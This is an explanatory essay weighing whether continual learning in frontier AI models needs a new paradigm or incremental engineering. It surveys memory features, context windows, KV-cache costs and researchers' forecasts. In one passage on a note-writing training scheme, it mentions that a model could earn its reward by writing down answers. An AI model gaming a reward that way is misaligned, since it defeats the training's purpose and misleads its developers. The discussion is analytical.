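# Does continual learning in frontier AI need a new paradigm or ordinary engineering?

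## What continual learning is and why deployed models lack it

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill from its own experience after deployment, without losing what it already had. People do this all their lives, but today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly do not. A model that has helped ten thousand accountants close their books still has the same internal settings it was released with. Some researchers expect that scaling up and refining existing methods will be enough to change this, while others think the field needs a new architecture or a different kind of learning system.

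The term is older than language models. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) describes a field that has mostly studied one narrow exercise. Researchers split a labelled dataset into parts with different categories, train a network on one part after another, and check whether it still recognises the early categories. Standard methods fail this check because training on new material destroys earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Recent work uses the term more broadly. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines it for language models as the problem of increasing competence over time. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) extends it to the growth of capability over the whole life of a model or agent, wherever that capability is stored.

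### Where the weights stop changing

A language model is a neural network that stores its knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors.

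Shorter stages follow, and each one changes the weights. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the usual sequence as midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Midtraining provides a transition between general text and the later material. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of data, in this case examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. The reward may reflect human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result.

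After training, the developer freezes the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Nothing a user types after the freeze changes the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that neither praise for a good answer nor a correction affects the weights. The Oxford article gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant, CodeBot, that makes the same mistake on a team's code after the team has corrected it a hundred times.

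Developers freeze models partly as a precaution. According to Transformer, if a model updated itself on all user feedback, malicious users could easily teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training. Safety testing also depends on the freeze. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, its findings apply to the released product because the model hasn't changed since the test.

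### What a frozen model can still take in

New information can still reach a frozen model as text. The context window is the text the model can attend to at once, including the question, the conversation so far and any attached files. By early 2026, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer, and two million tokens is roughly 25 novels. A model adapts to examples and instructions inside the window with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. For example, a model shown five invoices coded by a company's house rules will probably code the sixth correctly.

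The model keeps a KV (key-value) cache so that it does not have to repeat its earlier computation for each new token. The cache holds the internal values that let a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, attend to earlier tokens, and in a standard transformer it grows with every token. When the session ends, the model loses access to the cache unless another system has saved it. *Panini* (2026) notes that standard in-context learning also does not specify how to select, store or accumulate information over time.

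Two techniques carry information from one session to the next without changing the model's weights. Written memory consists of notes, summaries or documents that a model writes in one session and reads in a later one. Retrieval searches an outside store, such as a company's files or a user's old conversations, and places the relevant passages in the context window. Transformer compares a model that relies on these techniques to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead.

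A low-rank adapter is a small set of new weights attached to a model. Training changes only these weights and leaves the original ones frozen. An adapter takes about as much storage as a short phone video, and Google lets business customers train them for its Gemini models. But somebody still has to gather the data and start the training run, and adapters work poorly for large changes of skill, according to Transformer.

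### Three things that people call continual learning

Suppose a shipping company hires a woman for its accounts department. Over her first six months she learns in at least three ways, and people debating AI often treat them as one.

In the first weeks she remembers facts after hearing them once. She learns that one supplier bills in euros, that the finance director signs anything above a certain sum, and that the man in the warehouse hates phone calls.

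By the third month she has acquired skills. She now closes the monthly accounts in two days instead of a week, and could not write down everything that changed. She notices an odd invoice before she can say what is odd about it. Tests for this kind of learning have to be stricter than tests of recall. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a gain from experience count as continual learning only if it survives delay and interference, can be revised when the world changes, and transfers beyond the remembered episodes. The accountant would pass if she could still close the books after a long holiday, adjust when the company replaced its software, and work faster on a subsidiary's accounts that she had never seen. Improvement on one task straight after practice would be much weaker evidence.

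Some of what the accountant learns falls between a fact and a skill. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from the strategy game StarCraft II, where a player can win early by rushing weak units into an undefended base. Experienced players wall off their entrances, so the attack rarely happens, but the possibility of it shapes every game. A learner that stores only past episodes will have few examples of the rush to learn from. Similarly, the accountant guards against fraud by telephoning any supplier who announces a new bank account, though she may never have met a fraudulent one.

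In the fifth month she notices that most payment disputes come from wrong customs codes. The codes are outside her job description, but she chooses to spend her quiet afternoons studying them, without anyone setting the task or supplying the material. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to do much the same. It would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb what it learns without overwriting old memories. He said that existing methods, including the newest architectures, still rely on people to give them neatly packaged data.

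Current products with a memory feature do the first of these jobs and only a little of the others. ChatGPT has had saved memories since April 2024, and since April 2025 a background process has also gone through past conversations and written up what seems useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a rebuilt version in 2026, lists three aims: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences, and staying current, so that "is going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after July. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's own scores rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for factual recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for adherence to preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for accuracy over time.

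Those are real gains in the kind of learning the accountant did in her first weeks, but none of the three scores measures whether ChatGPT gets better at a task by doing it repeatedly.

Claude's memory works similarly. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes it as a list of topics that the user can read and edit, such as the user's role, projects, colleagues and coding style. Claude chooses what to save without being told, which is a small step towards deciding what to learn, but far short of noticing a gap in its own competence and practising until the gap closes. Notes can hold procedures as well as facts, and *When Memories Get Good* argues that context plus memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

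### Sorting systems by where experience is kept

Continual learning can also be divided by where new experience ends up. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning, CL1 to CL3, from a fully frozen system.

| Level | What changes with experience | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | A model that treats every query separately |
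| CL1, in-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | A long conversation with a chatbot |
| CL2, storage-based | An outside store that the system reads and writes | Across sessions | ChatGPT's memory, or an agent's files of instructions |
| CL3, parameter-based | The system's own parameters, such as its weights | Across sessions | Research methods that update weights during use |

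Formally, the system has an internal state z, which may include past messages, stored notes and weights. It draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), and after each turn an update rule changes z based on the input, the output and any feedback. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers on any day and for any user. Most chat products now combine the first two levels.

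By this standard, ChatGPT already does continual learning at the second level. The Oxford article uses the narrower definition, which excludes memory and retrieval because they don't change the model's weights. So two people can agree on how a product works and still disagree about whether it learns continually.

The taxonomy also does not measure how much a system has learned. A system that constantly updates its weights could get worse, and a weight change can last no longer than a conversation. Test-time training methods, for example, adjust weights using the inputs that arrive during use. *Nested Learning* (2025) classifies these methods as a form of in-context learning because the acquired knowledge does not persist once the context is gone.

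A model can change its own weights without building up skill over time. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that, in a November 2026 experiment, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly and raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The experiment covered a single family of models, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

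### Retraining and sample efficiency

Frontier models improve over time because their developers release new ones, and users' conversations may contribute. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, but it does not train on business or education customers' content by default. A correction someone types today could therefore influence a later model's weights.

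CodeBot is updated by periodic retraining. The version trained in January knows nothing about a software library that came out in March. Months later, its developer gathers feedback, then trains, tests and releases a second version. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such releases from their taxonomy, along with one-off fine-tuning by a user, because neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. It is as if the accountant never improved, but her employer sent her files to a college, which pooled them with thousands of others and sent a better-educated replacement the next year. The replacement might be excellent, but she would not know the shipping company the way someone who had worked there for a year would.

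Developers can update a model by fine-tuning its existing weights, so Transformer slightly overstates the contrast when it writes that updating a model means retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material. The same article describes how developers blend old data with new to limit forgetting. An update can therefore cost far less than a new model, and the distinction between retraining and continual learning could become less clear. If a developer fine-tuned a separate copy for each customer every night on data from that customer's working day, the process would be close to continual learning, differing mainly in who chose the data and judged the result.

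Sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience, is separate from continual learning. One new employee stops making an error after a single conversation with her manager, while another needs fifty. Both are learning continually, but the first is more sample-efficient. Some definitions of continual learning combine the two ideas, including one published by Snorkel AI, a company that works on training data: "sample-efficient online learning that's stable over long horizons."

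Current models show why it helps to distinguish efficient learning from lasting learning. In-context learning may need only a handful of examples, but its results are lost when the session ends. What a model learns in pretraining lasts, but pretraining takes more text than any person could read. The accountant learns from little experience and retains what she learns. A service with millions of users might make up for poor efficiency with volume if they all need the same skill. That would not help a model learn the habits of one accounts department, which produces a limited number of invoices each month.

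### Why forecasters care

Much of an employee's value after six months comes from what she has learned on the job. If an AI system needs the same ability to take over a whole job, then whole jobs cannot be automated until someone develops it, and forecasts of when that could happen depend on how hard continual learning is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made an argument of this kind in June 2025. According to Transformer, he called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck that nobody would remove within the next few years. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* questions the premise, cautioning that the ability is not obviously necessary for any particular goal and that language models appear to have reached new insights without it. Forecasters also need to specify which form of continual learning they mean. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* offers the three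 levels of Pacchiardi and colleagues as possible milestones. The second level is already commercially available, while the third is still mostly a research topic.

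## What counts as a paradigm shift and what counts as engineering

Whether continual learning needs a new paradigm depends partly on what counts as one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, that methods "within the existing paradigm" might be enough to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He meant training on ever more data and tasks, plus learning inside the context window. Later that year Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, looked forward to a "future paradigm of continual learning". He had in mind a language model like today's that works alongside someone for a week, gets a thumbs up, and is then trained to store what it learned in its weights. Amodei could accept all of that as part of what he calls the existing paradigm.

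This use of "paradigm" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a scientific community works from a paradigm, a shared set of examples of successful research from which its members learn which problems to work on and what a solution looks like. A shift happens when unexplained failures accumulate and the community moves to a framework with different questions and standards, as astronomers did when they stopped believing that the sun circles the earth.

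Almost nothing in machine learning meets that standard, while people use "paradigm shift" so loosely in everyday speech that it can include a big product launch. A more useful test is how much of today's kind of model a developer would have to replace.

### A scale of four steps

| Step | What changes | What the developer keeps | Example for continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaling and product work with known methods | Computing power, context length, notes and retrieval | The present kind of model and the way of training it | An assistant that rereads six months of its own notes |
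| 2. A new training recipe | What training rewards or imitates | The architecture, and existing weights as a starting point | Weekly training on what the model learned in its sessions |
| 3. A new architecture, still trained by gradient descent | The design of the network | The text data and the basic method, but usually not the old weights | A network with a memory module that changes its own weights in use |
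| 4. A different learning system | The pretrained language model itself | Possibly only the hardware | An agent that builds its knowledge from its own stream of experience |

Gradient descent means training a model by making small changes to its weights that reduce its error. Steps 1 and 2 count as engineering here, and step 4 counts as a paradigm shift.

People mean different things by "paradigm" when they argue about step 3. Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, runs a small memory module beside the main model, and the module updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input. Transformer discusses Titans and Google's later Nested Learning as new paradigms. Someone else could fairly reply that Titans is still a neural network that learns to predict text by gradient descent, as GPT-2 was. The two would agree about how Titans works and disagree only about whether to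 call it a new paradigm.

A practical way to tell a new recipe from a new architecture is to ask whether the developer can start from the weights it already has. If so, it can test the idea on a frontier model fairly cheaply. If not, someone has to pay for pretraining again before anyone knows whether the idea works at full size. Some cases are harder to classify, such as sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. It changes the architecture, but developers can sometimes fit it to an existing model, and they mostly use it to reduce the compute that long contexts need, so it belongs nearer to step 1.

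The scale measures how much of the present system has to be replaced, so a change that ranks low on it can still be hard to make. Amodei told Patel that longer context is an "engineering and inference problem", not a research problem, but added that he could no longer follow the details of how the memory is juggled. Someone can also think that much of the system has to be replaced and that the replacement is within reach. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants to replace far more of the present system, yet he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable".

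### Three earlier advances

The transformer is a step 3 change. Before Google researchers introduced it in 2017, the leading language systems were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer lets every token attend directly to others, so a computer can process a whole passage at once during training. Researchers had to train new networks from scratch to use it, but they still used gradient descent to train them to predict text. Most leading language models since then have been built on the transformer, so a step 3 change can be a major one.

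Learning from human feedback is a step 2 change. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI applied this to GPT-3 in 2022, starting from its existing weights. The resulting model followed instructions instead of just continuing the user's text, and ChatGPT came out the same year. The public saw this as the beginning of modern AI, though very little of the underlying system had changed.

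Reasoning training is also step 2, although many people called it a new paradigm. It relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check sets the reward. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was still a pretrained language model, but this training taught it to write out long chains of working before it answered. So a researcher who says continual learning needs "another o1" is predicting a new recipe, and someone who says no paradigm shift is necessary may still expect a jump as large as o1.

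### Is it hard, and is it needed?

Amodei answers these two questions separately. On need, he told Patel that existing methods would get "most of the way there" and could generate trillions of dollars in revenue without a model that learns on the job. On difficulty, he saw a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two anyway. He had already said in August 2025, according to Transformer, that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the same article, addresses only need. He says models stuck at roughly their current level without continual learning would still have a transformational impact.

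What is needed depends on the goal. Amodei is thinking of revenue and scientific ability, while Patel asks whether a firm could hand a whole job to a model. Patel (2025) estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many of the subtasks but not the whole job. Both could be right, since an industry can earn an enormous amount from subtasks.

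Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in a reply to Patel. He thought that something other than the inability to learn on the job was holding the models back on most useful tasks. In autonomous software engineering they still did worse than a person given three hours, which is too little time for on-the-job experience to matter much. His argument was about the models of mid-2025, and it weakens as agents manage longer tasks. Once a model can do a day's work competently, its failure to improve by the next day becomes more noticeable.

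### Who expects what

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, comes closest to a pure step 1 position. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, he argues that developers only need to "keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from the human ability. He also writes that continual learning will eventually be solved in a way that brings a new type of AI. He seems to expect something like step 4 one day and to think that it doesn't affect the industry's current course.

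Amodei also leans towards step 1. He says Anthropic is working on several routes, but longer context is the only one he describes in any detail. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reported. The quoted forecast doesn't include a method, but the date leaves little time to replace the language model.

Greenblatt's argument is a clear case for step 2. He suggested to Patel that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and updating on it, much as reinforcement learning does. Models do this worse because they are less reliable judges of their own work and learn less from each update. He called these gaps quantitative and said that both were narrowing.

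In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen sees two possible paths. On the first, existing pieces are enough, and a system writes notes, retrieves them, and later distils them into its weights. He thinks such combinations are often limited by the expense or technical difficulty of updating a model frequently, or differently for each user, rather than by a flaw in the idea. On the second path, something more fundamental has to change, because current models, unlike brains, have a hard boundary between what they learn in context and what they learn in their weights. The first path is step 2, and removing the boundary would probably take step 3 or more.

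Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a "major update" to the algorithms for language models and thinks the solution is three to five big papers away, according to Transformer. Because he expects an update to language models, his view suggests step 2 or 3 on the scale. The same article reports that Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in 2025 that the missing ability is a major bottleneck. This shows his view on whether the ability is needed, but not where he falls on the scale.

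Bing Liu, the textbook author, is unimpressed by the step 3 work so far. He told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, Nested Learning's lead author, how far the work went towards continual learning, he said it might be enough but he doubted it.

Sutton's position is harder to classify than his reputation suggests. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel introduced him as someone who thinks language models are a dead end, and paraphrased his position as a need for "some new architecture". Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who have founded Oak Lab, described the problem differently in their 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. Javed called it "absolutely an algorithmic gap". He objected to learning stopping after pretraining, not to pretraining itself. Their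 proposed solution gives every weight its own learning rate and continually introduces new random units. Javed said that developers couldn't apply it to an existing model but could use it to train a new foundation model from scratch.

This doesn't fit the table well, because the learning rule would change while the architecture might stay much the same. But it would require discarding the old weights, so in cost and risk it resembles step 3. Sutton's larger ambition, an agent that forms its own concepts and model of the world from experience, is step 4. So is the system that Yann LeCun, another prominent critic of language models, proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It would learn to predict how the world will respond to its actions and use those predictions to plan. Parts of it would still learn by gradient descent, but it would no longer be built on a pretrained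 language model.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, rejects step 1. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he claims that a language model's understanding has to be in its weights, not its context window. He leaves open whether a program that repeatedly gathered data and retrained the model could work. But he denies that a recent technique for generating low-rank adapters directly from documents would count as "real" continual learning.

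### How Patel changed his mind about architecture

Patel's view has changed the most. In June 2025 he saw "no obvious way to slot in online, continuous learning" to language models. He considered having a model turn a user's feedback into practice problems and train on them, but thought it sounded really hard. After interviewing Sutton that September, he said he expected language models to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence) first and then build successors like those Sutton describes. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) questioned the labs' approach of training models on one verifiable skill after another, arguing that it would have no future if the labs were really close to a human-like learner.

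By mid-2026 Patel no longer thought that architecture was "fundamentally the bottleneck". He suspected the loss function, the formula for what training should reduce. His view had moved from roughly step 3 or 4 to step 2.

The main difference between the two essays is that the later one describes candidate methods. One is on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without the record of a session as it would make with it. Another is "dreaming", in which the model builds a simulation of its work and practises there. This is close to the idea he had found implausible a year earlier, and he still called it speculative. He also wrote that nobody had yet shipped a model that learns different things for different users. So he changed his mind because promising ideas had appeared, not because one had worked. Since he is also a podcaster who says he is not an AI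 researcher, his shift is weak evidence about the technical question, though it is a fair sign of where informed opinion was going.

Patel still maintains that AIs can't do whole jobs as competently as people if they can carry only written notes from one session to the next.

### What we would observe at each step

If step 1 is enough, models with frozen weights should keep getting better at a particular job as their context and notes accumulate, and each new release should keep improving for longer. Byrnes proposes a demanding test in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. A developer would train a model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, put several textbooks on the subject in its context window, and ask it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail, and says that nobody has run the experiment. If the model passed,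 that would be strong evidence for step 1. Failure would count against relying on context alone for deep new concepts, but not against step 2, since the developer could still train the model on the textbooks. One of his critics in the discussion adds that automating AI research may not require learning that deep, because the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts.

If a new recipe is enough, developers should be able to take an existing model, train it on one customer's working week, clear its context, and find it better at that customer's work and no worse at anything else. The first versions would probably be crude. In 2025, Patel expected a broken early version of continual learning to appear before a good one, because labs have an incentive to release innovations quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that he expected something similar, with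 extra fine-tuning runs every week and later every day that would be "janky" at first and then more elegant.

The code editor Cursor already does part of this with Tab, a model that suggests edits and learns from which ones programmers accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Patel, and all of them serve the same objective. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this counts as continual learning but is very inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. A version of Tab that learned one team's habits from that team's edits alone would be much better evidence for step 2.

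Evidence for step 3 would be a new architecture that learns from experience better than a transformer when both have the same data, the same computing power and the best available training. Its lead would also have to hold or grow as the models get larger. The evidence so far falls far short of that. HOPE, the model built on Nested Learning, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but Transformer notes that it had at most 1.3 billion weights and that Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings.

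Step 4 is the hardest to confirm. Its supporters should expect language models to stall at learning individual jobs whatever recipe or architecture developers try, while some other system improves from a single stream of experience and eventually overtakes them. Only the success of that other system would confirm step 4. A few more years without continual learning would be equally consistent with a step 2 method that is slow to debug, or with companies putting their best people on something else because frozen models earned so much.

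## Whether long context and written notes are enough

The cheapest way to give a model something like on-the-job learning is to leave its weights alone and give it more to read. People who expect this to be enough reason roughly as follows:

1. Models learn well within a session.
2. Sessions can grow until they cover months of work.
3. Written notes can carry over whatever doesn't fit.
4. So nobody has to update a deployed model's weights.

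Patel rejects the conclusion but states the case for it fairly. A new hire may need six months to become useful. If the context window could hold all six months, a model could start every morning with that experience available. Pretraining's inefficiency wouldn't matter much either, because the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

Amodei makes his version of the argument in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He places in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and points out that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. His main evidence comes from programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while Claude reads the code into its context and starts work. Amodei says that customers seldom complain that the model lacks a year's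 experience at their company.

Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code already serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his own view, because it meant that everything the engineer spent six months learning was available in the context window. They largely agree about programming but disagree about how much of any other job is, or could be, written down. When Patel asked about his video editors, who spend months learning his taste, Amodei said that a model could study the old interviews, the edit history and the audience's comments, and ask the staff questions. To do this, a model would have to operate a computer reliably, and Amodei named that requirement as one of the things holding back deployment.

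In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Lambert argues that language model systems will learn continually, but not as people do. He compares the industry to aircraft makers who have stopped trying to build a bird and want to get from the Wright brothers' machine to the Boeing 737 as fast as possible. He offers weak support for his confidence. He reports that ChatGPT's memory has become much better for him and predicts that more powerful models will make it seem magical within 18 months. The improvement he reports, like OpenAI's own scores, is evidence of better memory but not of growing skill.

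### Training a model to write notes

The most detailed version of the argument is called prosaic continual learning, because it needs no theoretical breakthrough. When the model finishes a task, it writes short notes, such as that the company prefers German or which folder holds the manuals, and these stay in the context window of every later session. It also writes longer documentation of what it did and found out, which stays on disk until a later session needs it. Many programmers already work this way with Claude, keeping a brief file that every new session loads and that points to longer documents.

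Written notes work only moderately well so far, and one likely reason is that good notes are hard to write. The model has to separate information it got from the session from what was already in its weights, because only the former is worth writing down. It also has to predict how a fresh copy of itself will interpret a terse note. Reading notes takes skill too. In one informal comparison, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant remembered detail, while Claude ignored it.

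The proposal is to train both skills with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and writes its notes, whether or not it succeeded. The trainer then gives those notes to new instances of the model, sets them further tasks, and rewards the model for how well all the instances do together. In its simplest form the reward would be

R = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ − λL

where each S is the score on one task, L is the length of the notes, and λ sets how heavily length counts against the model. Without the penalty, the notes would grow until they no longer fitted in the window.

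A suggested mix of later tasks is about 89% similar ones, such as other work for the same company, 10% unrelated ones, and 1% exact repeats. The unrelated tasks teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Exact repeats have to be rare because otherwise the model could earn its reward by writing down the answer. If the trainer runs many tasks in a row, the model can also learn to correct and delete old notes.

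No experiment supports this scheme yet, and training would take a lot of compute because each reward depends on several complete tasks. A lab could still plausibly build it. Coding agents already summarise their own work when the context window fills up, which is much the same skill, and developers have good reason to train it. The scheme belongs at step 2 on the four-step scale because the model stays frozen once deployed but first needs a new kind of training to learn to keep notes.

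### How long a window lasts

Suppose a model has a window of 1 million tokens and reserves 500,000 of them for its current task. It does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, or 10,000 a day. The notes fill the other half of the window after 50 days. This is close to a worst case, because many notes could be pointers to documents on disk. If that cut the notes to 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

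A new model may be released before the notes fill the context window. It would start with the existing notes, compress them, and perhaps have a longer window to hold them. Lessons stored in weights are harder to transfer to a new model. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* raises the question of what would happen to learning on the fly when the model resets every two months. A customer who had spent those two months training a private copy might have to start again, whereas a file of notes works with any model that can read it.

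A second calculation assumes that the model keeps the whole record in its context window instead of relying on notes. At 30,000 tokens a day, roughly what a person might read or think at work, a window of 15 million tokens holds 500 days of experience. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* uses a higher estimate of 30,000 tokens a day for reading and another 60,000 for thinking at the speed of speech, or about 35 million tokens a year.

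Both estimates measure a person's experience, and a model's own record can be much larger. In the note-writing example, the model may use 500,000 tokens on each of ten tasks a day, or 5 million in total. A 15-million-token window would hold three days of this work. Screenshots can fill a window even faster. Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots a second, so a million tokens cover about half an hour of computer work.

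| What the window holds | Tokens a day | Days in 15 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on ten tasks | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| A person's reading and thinking, low estimate | 30,000 | 500 |
| A person's reading and thinking, Epoch AI's estimate | about 100,000 | 150 |
| An agent's full record of ten large tasks | 5 million | 3 |
| Screenshots, two a second for eight hours | 14.4 million | 1 |

Whether six months of work will fit in a context window therefore depends on what the model has to keep. For an accounts clerk whose work is mostly text, 15 million tokens could be plenty. An agent that works at machine speed, or by looking at a screen, would still have to discard nearly everything and rely on its notes, which in the example are one five-hundredth as long as the record they summarise.

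The context windows on sale haven't reached 15 million tokens. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 1 million, Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, 1 million would become 30 million in a year, but the largest windows Transformer found on sale in early 2026 were between 1 and 2 million. Cost seems to be a large part of the reason. Google DeepMind had a version of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro that accepted 10 million tokens, but according to Epoch AI, it chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run.

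### What the cache takes up

Most of that expense comes from the KV cache. Patel calculates the cache's size for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. For every token, each of the model's 80 layers stores a key and a value for each of eight attention heads. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. The total is 80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes, per token.

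For a history of 15 million tokens, the cache would take up about 4.9 terabytes, 35 times as much as the model's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes. The cache would become larger than the weights at about 430,000 tokens. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, makes the same point in a position paper and concludes that systems that learn continuously have to move information out of tokens and into weights.

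Llama 3 could not use a context anywhere near this long, so the figure only gives a sense of scale. It is large but not absurd. The eight-chip servers that ran most models at the beginning of 2025 had roughly 1 terabyte of fast memory. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, has about 14 terabytes, enough for two such histories and the model. An employer might pay for that if the model replaced a senior engineer, but probably not if it replaced a clerk. The history could be kept in cheaper storage overnight, but a standard transformer has to read the whole cache for every token it writes, so the history has to be in fast memory during working hours.

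Patel mentions two ways to reduce the burden, without saying how much either would save. Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the system reads and how much arithmetic it does, but the system may still have to store the full cache in case a later token needs it. Cache compaction replaces the stored values with a smaller set. A tenfold reduction would shrink the cache for the 15-million-token history to about 490 gigabytes, and one rack could hold 28 such caches. A hundredfold reduction would shrink it to 49 gigabytes, about a third of the size of the weights. But compaction loses information, and a full record was attractive because nobody had to decide in advance what to keep.

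### What Patel's 35 million measures

Patel compares the cache's 320 kilobytes per token with the size of the model's weights per token of training text. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion 16-bit weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 0.075 bits per token. The cache stores about 35 million times as much per token, and Patel connects this with how much better models learn from their context than from their training data.

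The comparison shows how much memory the cache uses to store experience, and why nobody can let it grow for a whole working life. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any one of them, and the text of the 15-million-token history fits in about 32 megabytes. The 4.9 terabytes hold the results of the model's calculations on that text. Storing them saves work but adds no information, because the model could recompute them from the text and its frozen weights. The comparison therefore does not show that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in its context.

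The figure of 0.075 bits per token is also only an average. If Meta had trained the same model on twice as much text, the figure would have halved, though the model would probably have known more. Much of the text on the internet is repetitive, and a model can use a single weight for millions of different sentences. At that rate, the 15-million-token history would take up 140 kilobytes, and there is no reason to think that this is the right amount of space for 500 days of somebody's job.

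### Why models get worse in long contexts

Users report that models use their context less well as it gets longer. Amodei says this may be because developers train models on short contexts and then serve them with long ones. He thinks the solution is to train on the longer contexts.

Patel takes this further and asks why training on office tasks should prepare a model to build a company from nothing if training on short tasks doesn't prepare it for long ones. He admits that he may be making too much of one remark, and he probably is, because a model that does poorly at lengths it wasn't trained on may still carry a skill from one subject to another. He makes a better practical point, that longer examples use more computing power, so the same budget covers fewer of them. Epoch AI adds that research slows down when each run takes weeks, because researchers have to wait for one result before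 choosing the next experiment.

A long context can cause trouble through its content as well as its length. Epoch AI cites Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a vending machine business. Models sometimes "derail" and lose large sums of money well before the context window is full. In ordinary use, a model can give too much weight to its own earlier mistakes in a long conversation, until the user gives up and opens a new chat. This is a serious problem for the argument that long context and written notes are enough, because that argument relies on experience making the model better.

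That evidence is from 2025, however, and Epoch AI also found that models were getting much better at using long contexts, partly because of reinforcement learning. Models also don't need perfect recall. A person who read a textbook last year can still do the exercises despite having forgotten nearly all of its sentences, and a model that retained as much from its first month in a job would be doing well.

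### The saxophone students

Patel's best-known objection is an analogy to a music lesson. In his June 2025 essay, a student tries the saxophone for the first time, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions, tries to play Charlie Parker, and fails too. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) describes an endless line of students who write the notes for one another. He doesn't believe any text could enable the next student to play well on the first try. He says the experience has to accumulate in somebody's brain at some point.

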